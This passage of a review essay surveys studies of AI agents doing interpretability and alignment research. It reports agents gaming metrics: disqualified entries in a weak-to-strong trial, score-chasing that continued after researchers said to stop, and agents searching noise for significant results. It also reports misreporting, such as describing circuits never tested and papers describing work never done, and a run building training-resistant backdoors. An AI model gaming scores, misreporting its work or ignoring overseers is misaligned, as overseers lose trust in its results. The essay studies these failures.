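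On the five circuits tested this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. On one circuit, which predicts acronyms, the agent's best run scored 0.30, higher than the published grouping's 0.16, but it was one of many runs. On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the published ones.

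This is a promising way to check a grouping, but it doesn't test the descriptions, since a good grouping with nonsensical labels would get the same score. Two heads that barely affect the output could also look interchangeable because swapping them changes almost nothing.

### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided doubtful labels by using 84 small transformers built to run known programs. Training had made their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. One transformer reads a series of letters and calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its first block of neurons detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer calculates the fraction.

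The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about what it does, and tests the hypothesis by intervening. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE can try another, up to three in all. It then gives each of the 163 components one of five role labels and a description, and works out what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
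|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role labels are too easy to be a good test of the agents. An agent that gave every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got 67% even though most of its descriptions were poor. The other rows show that, on a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed ideas that fit their observations but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half its code failed. Claude's tests often checked only part of the idea, though its code nearly always ran.

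Experiments helped here, since removing the testing stage lowered the share of tasks identified from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. This need not contradict Haklay and colleagues' finding, because their one-shot system still received the results of interventions that someone else had chosen. Having such results may matter more than who chooses the experiments.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model, in 76.7% of cases. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed the network, and in the other four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. So even when researchers can check an agent's answer against a known one, a correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested anything.

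The models ranked differently on a real network. For a 10-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions in the main test. Some parts of this circuit contain information about the answer but hardly affect it, and Gemini often treated them as causes, a problem that the tests on small artificial networks had not revealed.

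### Reviewing the agents' research

If the final answer doesn't show how an agent reached it, someone has to check the work itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent built with Goodfire's Scribe to do this. It reads a study's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold on new data or models. The researchers tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people.

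More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, though this count includes small coding errors that the research agents fixed in their next step. In a more serious case, an agent used only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the full model's, while reruns gave 0.72. The agent had understated the correlation, but nobody could have discovered the error from the report.

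Human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The reviewers were three of the paper's own researchers, with only one assigned to each project, so the human total may be low. MechEvalAgent ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which catches more real problems but raises more false alarms. The reviewers mostly accepted its judgments when they looked at them afterwards.

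The benefit came from running the code. When Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator only the report, or let it read the code but not run it, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%, which is no better than chance on yes-or-no checks.

### Whether review is now the bottleneck

Chenhao Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, thinks interpretability suits research agents unusually well because they can run every experiment on a computer and test causal claims directly. According to the summary of Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the bottleneck moved that year from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them.

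The later studies support much of this. Agents still had trouble running experiments in 2026, as GPT-5.4's failed code shows, but crashes are easy to notice. The more serious errors were harder to notice. Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that fires more on English, and Claude Code described circuits it had never tested. Chanin's Claude agent made a similar error when a bug led it to reject an idea it hadn't actually tried. In each case, someone had to look through the agent's work to find the problem.

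But other agents can do much of that work. MechEvalAgent found problems that people had missed, and a program could easily have compared Opus 5's 3.81 with its 4.50. Judging whether a description is right when nobody knows the answer is harder to automate. Rerunning an experiment shows whether its numbers are reproducible, but no number of reruns of the wrong experiment would have exposed the error in the old label for the Pythia head.

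This kind of review also doesn't test whether the unit being described is the right one. A head that fits its label 42% of the time might perform several functions, or it might perform part of a function that several heads share, as Bushnaq and colleagues found for attention to recent tokens. The circuit agents had to describe every head they received, and nobody asked them whether a head was the right unit to describe.

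## Random controls and the cost of running many tests

A result that reproduces exactly may still not be evidence of what a network has learned, because the method might give the same result on an untrained network. Researchers can check for this by running the method on a network with random weights.

Running many tests without correcting for their number can produce false positives. In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without this correction, and by chance some seemed to respond to the emotional content.

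*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has this problem and the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

### Probes on random networks

The paper's main experiments use probes. In one, which used 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then gave 100 copies of BERT new random weights and trained probes on those too.

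To compare them, they calculated a p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a score at least as good:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

If three of the 100 random networks matched the real one, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Researchers often call a result significant if *p* is 0.05 or less.

At every layer, the probes on the trained BERT did far better than guessing but not significantly better than the probes on random copies. This can happen because a review with the word "awful" produces different activations from one with "superb", whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

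Trained networks did do better than random ones in some of these comparisons. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts with for each token, and randomized the layers that process them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model did clearly better by its last layers, so training those layers had helped, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

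### SAEs and causal tests

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

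The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every position, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

Features in the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, while those in the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that fires only on "file" is easy to describe, so a high average score can come from uninteresting features.

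Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for descriptions (fully trained SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for classifying text (0.72), and 0.73 for editing what the model knows (0.72). However, one of their three designs let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, so "random" understates how much that SAE learned.

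Causal tests can also succeed on random models. In an interchange intervention, researchers use activation patching to check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They first need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained very flexible maps on random language models that couldn't complete the Mary-and-John sentences, and the algorithm's predictions were still right 100% of the time. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a map that makes them match.

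The problem doesn't arise if the maps have to be linear. But using a linear map means assuming that the network stores each variable in a flat subspace, and researchers who favor manifolds dispute that this is always true.

### What a random control rules out

If a method scores just as well on random networks, its score is not evidence that training produced what the method found. The trained network may still contain it. For example, BERT's early layers contain information about parts of speech because the embeddings contain it and it survives a pass through random layers.

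The same defense applies to SAEs. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may preserve or even sharpen the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE could be describing that structure correctly. When they passed word embeddings through a small random network, the outputs were easier for SAEs to rebuild from a few features than the original embeddings were. Whether training produced a feature may not matter for detecting a word in a text, but it matters a lot for explaining what the network learned.

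What a control shows also depends on what the researchers randomize.

| What they randomize | What it means if the real network does better |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training contributed to the result |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers | That block contributes to the result |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | The neurons' own directions matter |
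| The labels that a probe learns from | The probe found more than chance patterns |

The random rotation is the closest of these to Goodfire's comparison of neurons with random directions. It keeps all the information in the activations, but the axes no longer correspond to individual neurons.

None of these controls answers the comparison question, because neurons and SAE features could both beat their random versions by a wide margin.

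### Two explanations of the same network

Sometimes no amount of ordinary data can show which of two explanations is right. Statisticians call such questions non-identifiable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example.

Suppose a network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One researcher thinks A produces the output and B is a spare, and another thinks the opposite. Each ablates the supposed spare, and the output stays correct for both inputs. Testing more examples can't settle the disagreement, because there are only two possible inputs and both explanations get both of them right. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle it either, since each uses one neuron.

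The adversary that Bushnaq and colleagues used on parameter components would also fail to separate the two, because removing or restoring any amount of B leaves the output unchanged as long as A is intact.

A different experiment, forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0, can distinguish between the explanations. If A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that uses only A. The remaining explanation is that the two neurons work in parallel. A researcher who thought only A produced the behavior, and deleted A to remove it, would find that the behavior was still there.

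The experiment to run is obvious in this network, but in a large one, backup paths may become active only in certain contexts. Finding the interventions that expose them is an open problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many different explanations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

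These networks had far more capacity than they needed, and the number of valid circuits fell when the researchers trained one network on several tasks. Large language models perform many more tasks, so these counts may not apply to them. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone doesn't remove the problem.

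Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may not be necessary. If two explanations both predict a network's behavior and let people control it, either may be good enough. The case of the deleted neuron shows the limit of this view, because the explanations there made the same predictions for every ordinary input but different predictions about the effect of the deletion.

### The arithmetic of many tests

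Even when a question has one answer, running many tests produces many false findings. Suppose agents test 1,000 candidate units, of which 100 are real. The tests detect 80% of the real units, and 5% of the others pass by chance. That gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* uses the same numbers for scientific hypotheses in general. It adds that if the tests detect only 30% of real effects, 60% of the findings are false.

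If only 0.5% of the other units pass and detection stays at 80%, there are 4.5 false findings on average, or about 5% of the total. A stricter threshold usually requires more data to keep detection at 80%. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) recommended a threshold of 0.001 to keep false discoveries below 5% of the total.

*A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* objects that the 36% false discovery rate depends on assuming that only a tenth of the hypotheses are true. If 55% are true, the usual threshold of 0.05 already keeps the rate at about 5%. The objection is correct, but nobody knows what share of units in a neural network are real. If 90% are, as Cammarata's estimate for poles might suggest, false findings would be rare. But researchers can't assume that percentage in advance, because the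 tests are supposed to establish it.

With a million candidates, the percentages stay the same, but the 45 false findings become 45,000, far too many for people to check. If an agent also runs ten independent tests on each unit and reports only the best result, the chance that a false unit passes rises from 5% to about 40%.

### How agents search for a result

Agents do search like this. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54–98% of the time, compared with about 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. The request encouraged searching, so agents given a more neutral task might report fewer false positives.

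Some of the agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run. This didn't fix the problem, because they had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to count.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that recommended dropping the readings from unfavorable days. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned beliefs to agents, which then tended to choose final analyses that supported those beliefs. Many of the agents' reports passed a methodological review, since a report doesn't show the analyses the agent tried and dropped.

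Gunsilius and colleagues reset an agent's memory, which can't be done with a human analyst, and rerun it on many subsamples of the data. They then measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favorable. If it does so twice as often, a reported p-value of 0.03 should count as about 0.06. In simulations, this correction lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. The method needs many extra runs and an agent whose choices are reasonably stable. One agent, GPT-6-Luna, explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant.

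### Standard safeguards

The older remedies are simpler. Researchers can score an agent's description once, on held-out texts. They can also set the passing threshold before the agent sees any results, and correct for the number of tests. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 units a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.00005 for each unit.

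The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder and limits the share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and accepts the first *k* if the *k*th is at most 0.05 × *k*/1,000. With about 80 findings, the cutoff is 0.004, or 0.4%, close to the 0.5% in the example above.

These corrections increase the number of random networks needed as controls. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so no unit could reach a cutoff of 0.004, however good it was. Reaching that cutoff would take at least 249 random networks, and reaching Bonferroni's would take at least 19,999. An agent that tests thousands of units therefore needs either far more random networks or a way to pool results across units.

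### POPPER

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that agents should try to refute hypotheses rather than produce publishable results. It notes that data-analysis agents usually can't run new experiments on whatever produced the data. Interpretability agents can, which makes them good candidates for this approach.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, that works this way. It starts from a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and tries to refute the null hypothesis that it doesn't. Each round has four steps:

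1. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and a way to test it. It sees the names of the available data tables and columns but not the data.
2. A relevance checker rejects tests that don't follow from the null hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. Software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.

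An e-value works like the payout of a fair bet. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. POPPER accepts a hypothesis if the product of the e-values reaches 10, so it accepts at most 10% of false hypotheses, even though it decides after each round whether to continue. An agent that kept running ordinary tests until one succeeded would have no such limit.

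In the ZAP70 example, the conversion works out as *e* = 0.5/√*p*. The first test had a p-value of 1, so the product of the *e*-values fell to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third gave no result, which seems to have halved the product, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which raised it to 30.78.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on false hypotheses, which they made by shuffling the columns of real datasets. POPPER accepted 8–10% of these and 58–64% of the true ones. Without its relevance checker, it accepted up to 34% of the false ones. Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists were about as accurate as POPPER on one set of tasks, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

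The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents judge correctly what follows from the null hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one biology dataset, compared with 8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who reviewed 90 proposed tests judged 77% strongly relevant, while the relevance checker passed 85%. Both Claude models are now very old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

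Huang and colleagues did not try POPPER on neural networks. Researchers who did would need to choose its null hypotheses carefully, because shuffling data removes every relationship, and "no relationship" is easy to refute. A neuron that fires on Colorado has some relationship to Colorado, but thousands of random directions might too. A useful null hypothesis would be that the neuron predicts Colorado no better than the best random direction, or no better than an SAE feature.

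### When someone has to name the rival

Agents can apply most of these safeguards unaided, including holding out texts, randomizing weights, rotating activations and counting their own tests. The results of Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that researchers should use software to enforce the rules instead of trusting agents to follow them, but they don't need a new idea about the network to do so.

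The experiment with neurons A and B is different, because its designer had to suspect that both might be working. Likewise, someone had to suspect that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The label "cats and cars" would probably have passed every safeguard here, because the neuron would also respond to cats and cars in new photographs, and a random copy of the network would be unlikely to show the same pattern.

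## What happens when agents also choose the ideas

In most of the work described so far, people decided what to try and agents or software tried it. In three trials from 2026, people supplied a question or a score, and agents chose how to approach it. None of the trials required a new unit of analysis, so they can't show whether an agent could propose a good one. But whoever proposes a unit has to think of candidates, give up the ones that fail and notice when a test has stopped being informative, and the trials provide some evidence about how well agents do each of these.

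### A problem with a single score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, with two language models. The weaker model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weaker one.

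In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described giving this problem to a team of agents at Anthropic. In the main dataset, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

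Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and could read the others' findings and code.

The comparison favors the agents, because they worked for far longer and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this meant the agents were partly optimizing against the test data. Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified those entries.

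Results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about twice what people had achieved. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up this test badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

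One of the agents' methods, which achieved a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's activations for a direction that represents truth, then gives more weight to training examples on which this direction and the weak teacher agree. The method depends on a feature, but the agent didn't have to invent the idea of a truth direction or the technique for finding one. Like Claude's use of LISTA to improve SAEs, the method was a good new use of existing ideas.

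### How much direction the agents needed

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Nine other agents without starting points still reached almost three times the human score, but they made much less progress than the first nine.

The agents without starting points soon converged on a few approaches. The researchers sorted every idea into one of 11 families and measured the agents' spread across them by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents working in a given family. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.17 bits. With eight agents in one family and the ninth in another, the entropy would be 0.50 bits.

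More detailed guidance didn't help. In preliminary tests, agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas were alike, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test before committing to a large one.

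A follow-up from August 2026 suggests that newer agents may not need starting points from people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and they did about equally well in both sets.

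The agents still had human ideas to draw on, because all of them could read a survey of published methods before they started. On most faults, they converged on whatever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. The experiment shows only that one more idea from an expert added little to what the agents could already read.

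The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

The agents' instructions may partly explain why their methods were conventional. In two extra runs, agents could proceed only with methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well as the conventional ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, but in a separate behavioral test, one did much better and the other did worse.

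### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on questions whose answers can't be scored by a formula. They ran two "shadow evaluations". In each, an agent received the research question of an unpublished paper and wrote its own paper on it. The original authors then graded the agent's paper. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

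One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's persona as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differs from the old. A hospital might need to detect this if its mix of patients changed.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems themselves. But on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

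Kirgis and colleagues identified five types of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a good paper requires, and relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data.
- They responded uncreatively when reviews exposed flaws in the design of their research.
- They didn't back out of dead ends.
- They managed their resources poorly, leaving more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions, including limits on the length of the paper.

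The agents' main problem was how they followed up on their first ideas. Both graders found the ideas themselves reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and originality was the persona paper's best mark, at 3 out of 4. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of three methods gave some positive results. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap".

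AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it replaced it with a narrower and duller one. Either agent could have started again by giving the problem to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

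Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had no option to submit nothing, which may have made the detector agent more likely to report a negative result. The researchers disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity or something else, such as becoming locked into an early belief. But many of the same failures appeared when they repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Unlike the Claude agent, which had mostly avoided real data that had changed over time, that agent used it.

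Better software around the models might fix some of this. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese text of a *Nature* news report, an outside expert says the system had too few guardrails. But when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software after two pilot runs, its changes didn't address the fundamental problems. Wen and colleagues had also found that extra structure could make agents worse, although their agents could see from a score when an approach was failing.

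Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model, but a larger study from October also had poor results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes 135 papers that nine frontier agents wrote on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. The scientists also listed conditions that a good paper had to meet, and none of the papers met all of them. An integrity check was failed by 114 papers, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Kirgis and colleagues had not found this problem in their agents' final papers.

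### A score that stopped being useful

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact described three runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model artificial bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when it saw only some of them. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked each copy what it was trying to do. The answers showed that some agents had spent part of their time optimizing the metric instead of pursuing the goal. This didn't spoil the result, but a researcher who knew the task well had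 missed it.

In another run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor that would survive further training on unrelated data, without reducing the model's general ability. Software scored each submission by putting the model through a fixed round of further training and checking whether the backdoor was still there. The metric saturated almost immediately, so the agents could no longer use it to compare methods. They noticed this and devised harder tests, with stronger attempts to remove the backdoor. They used these tests to improve their methods and produced what the team considers a correct and useful result. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents did much the same.

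Agents can therefore sometimes revise a criterion as well as meet one. In the interpretability projects covered so far, people had always set the criterion for a pass. The agents kept the goal people had chosen, that the backdoor should survive training, but made the test of survival harder. A saturated metric is also easy to notice, while a bad unit of analysis may go undetected because descriptions of it can score well, as "cats and cars" probably would have for InceptionV1's V-shape neuron.

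The team believes this run went best because the agents had no score left to chase. That may be right, but a missing or poor metric isn't enough to make a run go well. In the third run, the agents had to collect evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and write a blog post arguing for it. Language models graded the drafts, and their ratings were noisy. Since a higher score always seemed possible, the agents kept trying for one, even after the researchers told them to try something else. The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

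In a later repeat of the blog-post run, one agent was a small exception. It restarted with no memory of the competition and began collecting real data, but went back to chasing the score after losing first place. Chanin had suggested hiding earlier attempts from his SAE agent for a similar reason. Restarting without memory might also have helped the agents in the shadow evaluations, though one agent is very little evidence for this.

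### What agents choose to study

In the three trials, people still chose the problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom by asking six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to read new papers on language processing and propose experiments inspired by them. Other agents then tried to run all 415 proposals, and a panel of language models judged the results.

The panel judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two of its three models also searched for earlier work to judge whether the experiment was new. By these judgments, 194 experiments were sound, valuable and new. But only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. Two-thirds built on the paper, and most of the others checked one of its claims. The agents were worse at choosing among their ideas than at producing them. Their top choice matched the panel's favorite more often than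 a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than whichever experiment the agent had written down first.

The choice of model mattered a lot. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way the panel didn't consider obvious.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared agents with whole research communities. Six models with access to papers published up to the end of 2025 wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers scored how well these proposals matched the ideas in papers that people published in 2026, and scored the human papers against one another in the same way. On average, the agents reached only 18% of the human level. The agents often arrived at the same problems as people but rarely at the same concrete approaches. Giving the agents more information about the field, or using many more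 agents, didn't close much of the gap.

Several of these models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better. Proposals also score higher when they agree with the field, so an agent that correctly rejected a popular unit of analysis might match few papers and score poorly. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities by having experts review some proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so most of these were probably weaker ideas.

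Small changes in people's instructions may also strongly affect what agents propose. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a system in which an agent writes its own research questions. In one run, the instructions set the field to computer science, and seven of the agent's 15 questions were about storage, caching and similar constraints. The agent seemed to be taking its topics from the limits on its own computer. In the next run, a sentence about societal problems replaced the field, and 14 of 15 questions were about such problems. The agent chose to study how chemicals in drinking water are monitored. Other instructions changed as well, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference.

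### Comparing the trials

| Trial | What people supplied | How success was scored | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Problem, data, existing methods and vague starting points | One number, available at any time | PGR of 0.97, with partial transfer |
| Concept bundles | Goal and metric | One number | Steady progress, with some agents optimizing the metric |
| Robust backdoors | Goal and metric | A number that saturated at once | Useful result after the agents devised harder tests |
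| Shadow evaluations | Research question and requirements for an answer | Expert review at the end | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |
| Blog post | The conclusion to argue for | Noisy ratings from language models | Almost no progress |

Agents' success was more closely related to how easily people or software could score their work than to how much conceptual structure people supplied. The agents on the blog-post run did badly even though they knew the conclusion in advance, while the weak-to-strong agents chose their own methods and did well. In the weak-to-strong trial, vague starting points helped but detailed plans didn't. The tasks also differed in difficulty, budget and model, so the table can't establish that scoring was the cause.

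*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they lack clear evaluation criteria and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. If agents do these tasks, their output may contain errors that nobody detects. Choosing a unit of analysis seems to be such a task, since experts misread the InceptionV1 neuron for six years.

The agent came closest to having to propose its own unit of analysis in the persona question, but people had already proposed that personas consist of traits and that the agent should look for a way to control them through the weights. The agent still had to choose which traits to study, and its human reviewer objected that the five main ones seemed hand-picked. The agent's own AI reviewer agreed, calling them "the friendliest possible case".

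## How long humans will need to supply the units

The time people spend proposing units limits how much agents can speed up interpretability. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a project takes 100 days: 20 to propose a unit and 80 for everything else. If agents do the rest 50 times faster, it takes 1.6 days. The whole project then takes 21.6 days, which is 4.6 times faster. Even if the rest took no time at all, the 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

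speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that stays at the old speed (here 0.2) and *s* is how much faster the rest becomes (here 50).

### When bad proposals become cheap

Researchers think hard about a proposal partly because a bad one wastes 80 days of testing. When a test takes 1.6 days, they can be less careful, so proposing a unit may take less than the 20 days the illustration assumes.

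Suppose a careful proposal takes 20 days and works half the time, while a quick one takes a day and works one time in ten. The average time to find a working unit is the time per attempt divided by the chance of success.

| | Testing takes 80 days | Testing takes 1.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful proposals | 200 days | 43 days |
| Quick proposals | 810 days | 26 days |

Before agents, careful proposals worked much better than quick ones, but now quick ones work better. The work takes 26 days instead of 200, a 7.7-fold speedup. This exceeds the supposed fivefold limit, even though nobody has become better at proposing units.

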